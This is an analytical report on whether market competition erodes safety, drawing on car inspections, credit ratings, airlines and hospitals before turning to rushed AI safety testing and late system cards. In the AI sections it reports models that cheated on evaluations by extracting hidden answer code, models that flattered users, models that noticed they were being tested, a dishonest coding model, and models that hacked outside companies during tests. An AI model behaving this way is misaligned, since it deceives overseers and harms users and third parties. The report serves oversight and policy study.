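The New York study mainly counted rivals within two blocks, so even a station with none may have had several a short drive away. That makes it hard to measure the effect of the first rival. Chile is a better place to study this because its government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each town, and about half of the local markets outside Santiago have only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies 13 markets in which the government let in another firm. It uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare results for the same car at the same station before and after the new firm arrived.

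A new competitor raised the overall pass rate at existing stations by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part of the test rose by about 5 points from 90%, so stations were failing about half as many cars on emissions as before. Most of the increase came when a second firm entered the market, and later entrants added little. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the new station opened. The existing stations knew it was coming and may have wanted drivers to see them as lenient.

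This also helps explain why the effect in New York was so small. If stations there already had several competitors within reach, one more would have made little difference. When Barahona and colleagues used a similar method in Santiago, where many firms compete, they also found almost no effect.

The sudden jump is puzzling at first, because two stations that share a fixed number of cars gain nothing if both become lenient. Barahona and colleagues explain it as a coordination problem. Suppose two stations share 120 cars a week at a fixed price of $20. Leniency costs a station $5.50 per car on average, because the government might catch it and cancel its contract. If only one station is lenient, it attracts 80 of the cars. After subtracting the expected penalties, a station earns:

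| | Rival is honest | Rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Station is honest | $1,200 | $800 |
| Station is lenient | $1,160 | $870 |

Both stations earn the most if both are honest. But a station that expects its rival to be lenient earns more by being lenient too. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or lenient, it can expect to earn $1,015 from leniency and $1,000 from honesty, so leniency is the better choice. A single company that owned both stations would have no reason to cheat, because it would earn $2,400 from honest tests and $1,740 from lenient ones.

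Competition seems unlikely to have been correcting overly strict monopolies in Chile, where stations are not allowed to sell repairs and earn little from retesting rejected cars. A more serious concern is that the estimated effect is smaller and less precise without an adjustment for gradual changes at each station, such as ageing equipment.

The evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on pass rates. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in markets that gained a competitor, but this estimate is based on only seven markets and has a wide margin of error, and the effect fades after two years. The estimate also looks too high, because the researchers calculate that competition among Santiago's many stations raises vehicle emissions by 31%, and vehicles are only one source of fine particles, along with industry and wood stoves.

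Road accidents did not rise, even though stations had also become more lenient about brakes and steering. Perhaps drivers repaired dangerous faults anyway, because they would be in the car if the brakes failed. That would fit the idea that leniency does the most damage when somebody else bears the harm. Alternatively, mechanical faults may cause too few accidents for a change to show up.

Sweden tried to avoid these problems when it ended its state inspection monopoly in 2010. Inspection firms there are not allowed to repair or sell cars, so a lenient test cannot win them repair work, and they set their own prices. Even so, across 22.5 million tests from 2010 to 2015, one more competitor raised a typical station's pass rate by about 0.8%, or by 1.9% with a method that tries to correct for how firms choose their locations. The effect is modest, but it suggests that competition can make inspectors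 lenient even without fixed prices or a repair business.

### Should one firm inspect every car in a town?

Barahona and colleagues propose giving each local market to a single firm. Firms would compete for the contract by offering the lowest inspection price, but drivers could not then leave the winner for a rival. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already have such systems.

The researchers calculate that vehicle emissions are 31% higher in Santiago, and 19% higher in the rest of Chile, than they would be with one testing firm per market. In Santiago, the benefits of emissions testing are now 3.6 times its costs, and they estimate that a single firm would raise this to 5.9 times. Nobody has tried using a single firm in Santiago. The calculation assumes that stations in a city of seven million would respond as those in smaller places did, and that a single firm would catch and reject every car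 in poor condition.

Monopolies are usually criticized for charging more for worse service. Price is less of a concern here, because the winning bid caps what a firm may charge, and larger contracts in Chile have attracted more bidders and lower bids. Officials' weekly reports did not show cleaner stations or fewer closed inspection lines after a competitor arrived. Inspections did become 26% shorter, falling from about 25 minutes to 18 or 19. This may partly reflect better service, but it may also reflect less careful inspections.

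A government that wants to keep several firms could assign each driver to one. Drivers who wanted to change stations would have to swap places with another driver or pay a tax. A station could then gain few customers by becoming known as lenient. But according to officials in Chile, restricting drivers' choice might be unconstitutional unless the government could clearly show a large enough public benefit.

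But a dominant company won't necessarily be careful. The sole inspector in a Chilean town works under a price cap and a contract that usually lasts ten years, and officials visit about once a week and can take the contract away. It also can't grow by passing more cars, since every driver in town already has to use it. DiDi, by contrast, became dominant through a subsidy war rather than a public tender, and it still wanted more rides after Uber left China.

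### Credit ratings and the value of a good name

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company usually pays for the rating and wants a high one so it can borrow more cheaply. Investors use the rating for free and lose money if it is wrong. The agency is much like a car emissions inspector, whose customer wants a pass while other people breathe the exhaust.

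*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened when Fitch, long a small agency, grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare them.

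The two older agencies gave higher and less useful ratings where Fitch had a larger share. In one version of the analysis, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. The ratings also became worse at explaining the interest rates that investors demanded.

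Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that ratings there were not worse simply because defaults were harder to predict. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to how much companies were borrowing or how profitable they were. Becker and Milbourn got similar results when they replaced Fitch's actual market share with one predicted from its position in 1995, before most of this growth. These checks make it fairly likely that competition itself lowered the quality of ratings, although Fitch did not choose its industries at random.

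One explanation Becker and Milbourn favor is the value of a reputation. Defaults are rare and may come years after a rating, so a rating agency can give generous ratings for a long time without being caught. It has a reason to be accurate only if people's trust will earn it enough money later.

Suppose an inflated rating would keep a client worth $1 million but has a 30% chance of ruining the agency's reputation. If that reputation is worth $5 million in future profits, inflating the rating costs $1.5 million on average, so refusing is more profitable. If new competition reduces those future profits to $2 million, the expected cost falls to $600,000, and inflating the rating becomes more profitable. The agency has less to lose, even though investors are as likely to spot a bad rating as before.

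Competition can lower safety even when customers can't observe it, by reducing the future profits a company would risk in a scandal. A company that expects high profits for many years has more reason to avoid a scandal than one that barely breaks even and may be gone in two years.

### Do less profitable airlines have more accidents?

Before 1978 the US government controlled airfares, so airlines competed on service instead. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) addresses the concern that airlines under financial pressure might save money on maintenance, training or newer aircraft. This concern was an old one, but it grew stronger after deregulation. Passengers would notice a smaller meal much sooner than a postponed repair. In related work, Rose describes the fear that US airlines' good safety record had depended on the old controls.

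Rose used data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, in a model of roughly this form:

expected accidents = number of flights × exp(β × last year's profit margin + other factors)

Here "exp" is the exponential function, which keeps the expected number of accidents above zero. A negative β means airlines with lower profits have more accidents per flight. Rose used the previous year's profits because accidents are expensive, and the losses from a crash could otherwise be mistaken for its cause. The other factors included flight length, the airline's experience and whether it flew in Alaska.

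Lower profits were associated with more accidents, mainly among smaller airlines. The result also held for less serious incidents, though those figures are less reliable because a careful airline may report more of its near misses. Accidents were rare, averaging about 1.3 per airline per year, with a fatal one about every six years, so a few crashes could noticeably change the estimates.

Rose's result supports only half of the argument that competition makes flying more dangerous. The argument also requires that deregulation lowered profits, which Rose did not test in this study. Rose says the result is not an argument for or against deregulation. It can help safety inspectors decide which airlines to watch.

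A later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, according to a Brigham Young University summary. Each 10% deviation from the target went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. If so, the most dangerous airline is one close to its target, where a small saving might decide whether it meets the target. An airline in deep trouble may be safer than Rose's results would suggest, perhaps because its managers have given up on the target or because regulators are watching it. However, Rose measured how profitable an airline was, while Madsen measured how far its profits were from its own target.

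### English hospitals under two price systems

The strongest evidence that competition can improve safety comes from England's National Health Service (NHS), but the NHS also provides evidence of the opposite effect. Reforms in the 1990s made hospitals compete for contracts with local public agencies, which bought care on patients' behalf and bargained over its price and quantity. Burgess, Gossage and Propper, in *Competition and Quality*, compared death rates after heart attacks across areas and over time, and found that competition appeared to make care worse.

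In 2006 the government introduced a different kind of competition. It paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment and gave every patient a choice of five hospitals, according to *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, a summary from the NBER, an American economic research organisation. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) used records from 162 hospitals to compare areas where patients had several realistic choices with areas where they had few. After the reform, patients in the more competitive areas were less likely to die and left hospital sooner, while their treatment cost the same. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper and colleagues, 2011) also found that heart-attack deaths fell in more competitive areas.

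This is what we would expect from the quality-spending rule. An agency bargaining with two hospitals in the 1990s could easily compare their prices, but probably found it much harder to compare their patients' chances of survival. A hospital could win the contract by charging less, and might make up the difference by spending less on nurses or equipment. After 2006, hospitals could not offer discounts, so they had to attract patients in some other way.

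Results from the United States are similar. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals fixed prices, and Gaynor's 2006 review found that most studies of Medicare patients showed better care where hospitals faced more competition. The results were mixed for patients with private insurance, whose insurers bargain over prices.

A weakness of the English studies is that they measured heart-attack care, and someone having a heart attack does not compare hospitals. Colla, Bynum and colleagues (2016) point out in *Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the U.S. Medicare Population* that an ambulance usually takes the patient to the closest hospital or to one it is affiliated with. A hospital therefore has little to gain, at least directly, from trying to attract these patients with better heart-attack care.

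Defenders of the measure reply that this is an advantage, because if patients chose their hospital, the sickest might seek out the best one and make its death rate look bad. They argue that a hospital competing for hip operations may improve its management or staffing as a whole, which also helps people who arrive by ambulance. This is plausible, but it makes heart-attack deaths only an indirect sign of the effect of competition.

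Another problem is that hospitals with many competitors are mostly in cities. If city hospitals adopted a new heart treatment sooner than rural ones after 2006, deaths would have fallen faster in cities even without the reform. Comparing each area with its own past removes permanent differences between city and countryside, but not those that began after 2006. The reform also introduced patient choice and fixed prices together, so the studies can't separate their effects.

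The hospital studies are still good evidence against the idea that competition always harms safety. They are less conclusive about whether fixed prices caused the change, because New York also fixed the price of a car inspection, and competition there made inspectors more lenient. In both markets, firms competed by giving customers what they wanted, which was survival for patients and a certificate for drivers.

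### When rivalry lowers safety and when it raises it

In 2004 the economist Andrei Shleifer argued, in Bennett and colleagues' summary, that competition in developing countries forces firms to bribe officials. An importer that avoids a $100 customs duty by paying a $20 bribe can charge $80 less than an honest rival, which must then pay bribes too, accept a loss or leave the business. The pressure is the same whether the managers are greedy or decent. A sole importer would have no rival's discount to match, though it might still pay the bribe to make more money.

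By this argument, competition can spread misconduct only if misconduct saves money or pleases customers and the firm is unlikely to face a serious penalty. The argument does not predict how large the effect will be. In Barahona and colleagues' model, some stations may return to honesty when there are many competitors, because a station that joins a crowd of lenient ones gains few extra drivers and may do better to avoid the risk of punishment. Their data support this only slightly.

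The studies suggest that rivalry is most likely to lower safety when customers compare prices or speed closely but can't judge safety. The auction in which bakers bid to make ghost vendors' cakes fits this description well, as do background checks in ride-hailing.

Competition is also dangerous when customers want the less safe option and other people bear much of the harm, as with emissions tests and fast delivery. Setting a fixed price in such a market would not help and could make matters worse, because firms that can't offer discounts have more reason to compete on speed or leniency.

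Low profits add to both dangers. A firm may be unable to afford a safety measure, or may decide that its reputation is no longer worth protecting. The evidence for this is weaker, because the airline studies disagree and Becker and Milbourn did not measure the value of a reputation directly.

Competition can raise safety when customers want safety and can judge it, or when someone who chooses on their behalf can. It helps if firms cannot undercut each other's prices and if they profit from each extra customer. English hospitals after 2006 come closest to meeting these conditions, although patients surely knew less about their chances of survival than the simple theory assumes. Competitors can also help by monitoring each other. Bennett and colleagues suggest that an honest firm has reason to check whether its rivals are gaining customers by breaking the rules.

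Stronger enforcement can make honesty more profitable than leniency even when the other conditions are bad. In the example of the two inspection stations, raising the expected cost of leniency from $5.50 to $7 per car would make honesty the better choice whatever the rival did. That increase would be hard to achieve because leniency is hard to detect. Chilean officials already make frequent unannounced visits, but an inspector who sees a car pass usually can't tell whether someone manipulated the test. When both stations in a town are lenient, neither has an unusual pass rate that would alert officials.

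## Have AI developers cut safety work to release sooner?

Some AI developers have shortened safety tests to meet a launch date, released models before publishing the test results, and launched at least one update that their own testers had doubts about. Evidence that a rival's plans led to a particular shortcut is rarer. No agency investigates AI launches the way the NTSB investigated Uber's crash, which it could reconstruct from the car's data, so most of the evidence comes from unnamed employees, lawsuits and the companies' own statements.

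### One week to test GPT-4o

Testers compressed the safety evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal. The model, launched on May 13, 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Some of the safety staff complained, and one person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

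OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. The team had rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with senior managers that they would launch an earlier, tested version if the results were alarming. That precaution is sensible, but it works only if someone has time to study the results, and the team had warned OpenAI's safety advisers that they would have little time.

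The week was also only part of the testing. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes OpenAI's statement that outside red-teamers had access to versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before launch. They continued working until late June, six weeks after launch. Some of the later testing probably covered multimedia features, which OpenAI had held back.

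The Washington Post blamed the launch date and did not mention a rival, but the launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. It also reported a later analysis that found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The published system card rated persuasion "medium", the highest rating at which OpenAI permitted a release. This is the best-documented case of a developer rushing safety tests to get ahead of a competitor, although it still depends on unnamed sources.

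### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), a summary of the article, says the newspaper spoke to eight people. It also says testers discovered some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. One person testing o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, called the change "reckless".

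The most specific criticism concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialised data. A tester can fine-tune a model on virology, for example, to find out how much it could help an expert who wanted to misuse it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. Testers also complained that they sometimes evaluated an unfinished model rather than the one customers would get.

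OpenAI said the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that automation had made its testing more efficient. It added that there was no agreed standard for fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance of speed and thoroughness. The first two claims could explain why testing took fewer days, but not why OpenAI ran the fine-tuning tests only on its weaker models.

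The testers attributed the rush to competition. The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with, and TechBriefly adds the Chinese company DeepSeek. A tester quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* said that, with more demand for the technology, "they want it out faster". The testers knew how much time they had, but outside testers were probably not present when executives chose the release date. Their account of the motive is therefore weaker evidence than their account of the testing.

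### How long outside testers get

Companies don't routinely disclose how long their own staff test a model, but the time given to outside testers is sometimes public. Most of the figures below come from miclchen, who compiled them with an AI model's help and only spot-checked them. METR is an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government.

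| Model | Launch | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 2 to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
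| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these periods reaches the 20 business days (about four weeks) described as appropriate for most evaluations in the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, has the shortest period in the table. The periods don't show a steady decline, since METR had more time with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier. Early press coverage of o3 suggested that METR's time was shrinking. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* preserves the resulting correction that METR had not meant to say it had less time than with o1. The large drop seems to have come between GPT-4 and late 2024.

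Testers with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Giving testers more time means the developer's staff must supervise them for longer, and it may delay the release. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the tested version is not the one released.

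A simple calculation gives a sense of the loss. Suppose testers have an even chance of finding a certain flaw in two months, and are as likely to find it on one day as on any other:

chance of finding the flaw = 1 − 0.5^(days of testing ÷ 60)

In seven days, testers have about an 8% chance of finding the flaw. To have a 50% chance in a week, they would have to work almost nine times as fast. Automation might achieve that for a test that asks a model thousands of standard questions. That speedup seems less plausible for a flaw nobody has thought to look for, although testers do know where to start from experience with earlier models.

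Apollo Research, a British company that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, received a first version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. The model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo expected better experiments to take a significant amount of time, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5, 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The timing suggests a race, but it is unclear whether Apollo asked for more time or whether Anthropic would have agreed.

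In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support the company's claim that models up to Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. This doesn't mean the models were dangerous, but Anthropic had already been selling Opus 4.6 for three months.

### When more time would not be enough

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model kept cheating, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement, and it is not obvious that another week of testing would have produced one.

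METR still judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical level for self-improvement, partly because of other test scores and the general trend in AI abilities. It was reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed the model's misbehaviour, but warned that a later model might learn to hide such behaviour. METR wrote that checking for this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which the usual test before release does not provide.

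In April, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of getting round all of the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers in its own red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's account of the fix and the outside tests.

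### Models that arrived before their safety reports

It is easier to establish when a company published a system card than how well it tested a model.

| Model | Launch | System card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 87 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 22 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | 6 weeks later |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 5, 2026 | Same day |
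| Grok 4.5 | July 9, 2026 | 5 days later |

The companies had different explanations. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, though anyone could use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (AllSides, 2025) and published some safety results for it a month later. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the model. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities but gave no results.

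Hendrycks may well be right, because a company can run tests without publishing a card. But outsiders then can't tell whether it tested thoroughly or barely at all. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, asked which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but customers had reason to ask the same questions.

None of these companies said that competition had delayed a card. That explanation is a guess, though a plausible one, because a company that waits to finish the card may have to launch later.

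Reporting has since improved at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI published its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on launch day, and Google did the same for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Competition had not eased by then, so companies can report promptly despite it. Criticism and new laws may have helped, and a company can write most of a card while the tests are still running.

One remaining gap is that GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive and more capable version, had no system card of its own. It appears to be the same underlying model with more computing time for each question. OpenAI had defended this approach with GPT-5, saying that the ordinary version's results were a strong guide to the Pro version's. But it tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology, because the ordinary version was already close to a danger threshold and extra computing could raise its score. That good reason for separate testing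 could also apply to later Pro versions.

xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 without a card, Forkast reported. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed within days. Its stated primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities, and the coding scores come first. But it also reports safety tests, including one in which the model complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests under attack. That is much more than xAI disclosed when it launched Grok 4.

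Exceeding a safety limit is more serious than publishing a safety document late. In August 2025 xAI published a safety policy that required its models to lie less than half the time in a test of honesty under pressure. Within about a week it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Drew reported this as a violation of the policy in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI argued in the model card that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. That may be true, but xAI made the exception after seeing the score.

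### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, praising poor ideas, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and on May 2 published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that adding these ratings had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Before launch, the results of its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested for flattery, although its published rules for the model prohibited it. OpenAI launched the update because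 users had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial were also more likely to come back each day. Flattery is therefore a safety problem that a company can make worse by giving customers what they want, as a lenient car inspector does. A user who enjoys the praise has no reason to switch to a more honest chatbot, and may not recognise it as flattery.

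OpenAI's decision to launch comes close to the definition of corner-cutting, because it had a warning and could have delayed a routine update by a week or two to investigate. However, it did not skip a scheduled test, the warning was vague, and the user results were clear. OpenAI then promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when it could not measure them precisely.

OpenAI did not mention a rival in its account. The evidence for competitive pressure comes from later that year. According to the same New York Times investigation, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and that users were not connecting with the newer, safer version of the chatbot. The company set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Managers therefore knew that making the chatbot safer could drive users away, but this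 doesn't establish that OpenAI weakened any safeguard in response.

### The lawsuits over suicides

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and cut months of planned safety testing to one week. In November, seven more lawsuits made similar allegations about GPT-4o, four of them concerning people who had died by suicide.

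OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that he had been at risk long before he used the chatbot.

The claim about the week of testing does not independently confirm the Washington Post's report, which had been public for a year when the family sued. Litigation could still add a lot of evidence, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over emails and test schedules. Even if those documents proved that the launch was rushed, the families would still have to link the missing tests to the deaths.

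OpenAI made such a link more plausible in August 2025, when it acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. Testers who have only a few days are more likely to run thousands of short conversations than to imitate a teenager who returns every night for months. But a careful company might have missed this weakness too, and in 2024 few people had studied chatbot use over such long periods.

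The number of deaths alone is weak evidence of ChatGPT's effect. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died even if chatbots did not exist, and ChatGPT may have persuaded others to get help. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar users of different versions, for instance before and after the update that made ChatGPT more flattering.

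An earlier case concerned Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company and Google after he died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI's founders considered Google too cautious and left it to launch such a product quickly. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

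### Grok's images of real people

At the end of December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Some of the people shown were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The group did not see the original photographs or the requests, so its estimate includes some images that were not of real people or that the person shown had agreed to.

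xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers. In mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation, it said it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. SpaceX, which had since taken over xAI, warned investors in 2026 that investigations into the images could cost it access to some markets, Transformer reported.

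xAI could hardly have been unaware of the risk. In May 2025, seven months before the scandal, Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, mentioned a report that Grok would undress photos of women when asked. Other companies' image tools already refused many such requests, and xAI restricted its own within weeks once governments acted. So it knew of a safety measure, could have taken it and did not, which leaves only the motive in doubt.

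The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI had loosened its rules on sexual content while trying to make Grok more popular, and that for most of 2025 its safety team had only two or three people. The people harmed were mainly women who had no say in the matter. A company that is behind its rivals may be tempted to attract users by offering what those rivals won't. But Musk had complained for years that other chatbots were too restricted, and might have chosen the same rules without competition.

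### What testers and employees said in 2026

In July 2026, outside testers said they were getting far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several groups often had to share one connection to a model, with capped usage. Testing costs were also rising. The head of one testing company said a realistic test of hacking ability would require unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

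Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. A tester who demands another month may not be invited back. OpenAI, for example, had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

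Coverage is also patchy. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation in partnership with a company between November 2025 and June 2026, a period in which Anthropic and OpenAI released several frontier models. METR did other work in those months, such as its review of Anthropic's risk report. A shortage of testers could cause such a gap even if every company allowed plenty of time for testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a fixed testing period helps both sides plan but makes testers more likely to run out of time before they reach a confident conclusion.

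Some testers now think the period before release is the wrong one to worry about. OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face before any customer could use them, during an internal test for which OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a similar admission from Anthropic, whose models hacked three companies. Switching off safeguards is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do if the model can't reach the outside world. The containment failed, and postponing every launch by a month would not have prevented that.

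*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports on internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, which more than two dozen people described in November. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some feared executives would put profit first. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

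These warnings are about decisions the companies have not yet made. They are good evidence that people close to the models see a conflict between safety and revenue, but not that the companies cut safety work, because the companies were still holding the models back when the employees spoke.

### Efficiency or corner-cutting?

The companies' defence has some merit. Software now runs many tests that people used to run by hand. Most releases are also smaller steps than GPT-4 was, so repeating six months of tests for each one would be wasteful. Charnock and colleagues suggest lighter outside access for minor updates and deeper access for large jumps in ability. But a company can't always tell beforehand which updates are minor. For example, an update to an existing model made ChatGPT flatter its users.

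Some developers have also accepted delays or lost sales. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI then offered the public GPT-5.5, which was about as capable, with safeguards to block dangerous requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that Anthropic's warnings were clever marketing. Even if the warnings attracted attention, Anthropic gave up sales to customers outside the selected organisations while OpenAI served them.

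OpenAI has also shown restraint. It restored only limited access to an internal model designed to work alone for long periods, and wrote that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. It also released Astra in stages, although the second stage, which opened access to all paying ChatGPT users, was due within days of the first, leaving little time to notice anything but a glaring fault.

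If testing has become more efficient, it should take fewer days but be just as thorough. A company could show this by listing its planned tests before it sets a launch date, then reporting which ones it ran, which it dropped and why. The fine-tuning tests that OpenAI reportedly did not run on its newer models would have appeared on such a list.

A more direct check would be for an independent group to spend two more months testing a model that a company had tested for a week, and count the serious flaws the company missed. If the group found almost none, the short test was probably good enough. If it regularly found dangerous ones, automation had not made up for the lost time.

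Neither check would reveal whether competition was to blame. To find out, researchers could compare a company's launches within two weeks of a rival's launch with its other launches, and see whether testing was shorter or managers overruled more warnings. They would need to compare models with similar gains in ability, because a company may answer a rival with a minor update that needs less testing. Launch dates are public, but testing schedules and warnings are mostly in the companies' files.

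## Which mechanisms carry over to AI releases?

Six mechanisms link competition to poor safety in food delivery, transport, car inspection and credit ratings. Three apply to AI releases with little change: buyers cannot see how safe a product is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and customers sometimes reward the unsafe feature. The other three apply in part. One of these is companies copying a rival's risk-taking. The racing hypothesis depends most on this mechanism, but most of the evidence for it comes from theory and an experiment with volunteers.

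| Mechanism | Example from another market | Does it apply to AI releases? |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot see safety | Kitchens behind a delivery app | Yes, though business customers can test for some problems |
| The harm falls on outsiders | Pedestrians hit by delivery drivers | Yes, and the harm could be far larger |
| Firms copy a rival's risk-taking | Car inspectors in Chile | In part: theory supports it, but direct evidence is thin |
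| Work passes to third parties nobody checks | Bakers behind ghost vendors | In part: many of the third parties have a name to protect |
| Customers reward the unsafe feature | Fast delivery, lenient inspections | Yes, for flattery and persuasion |
| Firms hide problems from inspectors | PDD and Cruise | In part: the motive exists, but there are few inspectors to hide from |

### What buyers and developers can see

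A delivery platform can inspect a restaurant's kitchen even though diners can't, but an AI developer may not know how safe its own product is. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare a complex AI model to aviation software, whose safety customers cannot check directly. Those customers can't pay more for the safer version or put pressure on a company that spends too little on safety. The developer has a milder form of the same problem, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can try every possible input. A company may therefore honestly believe that a risky model is safe.

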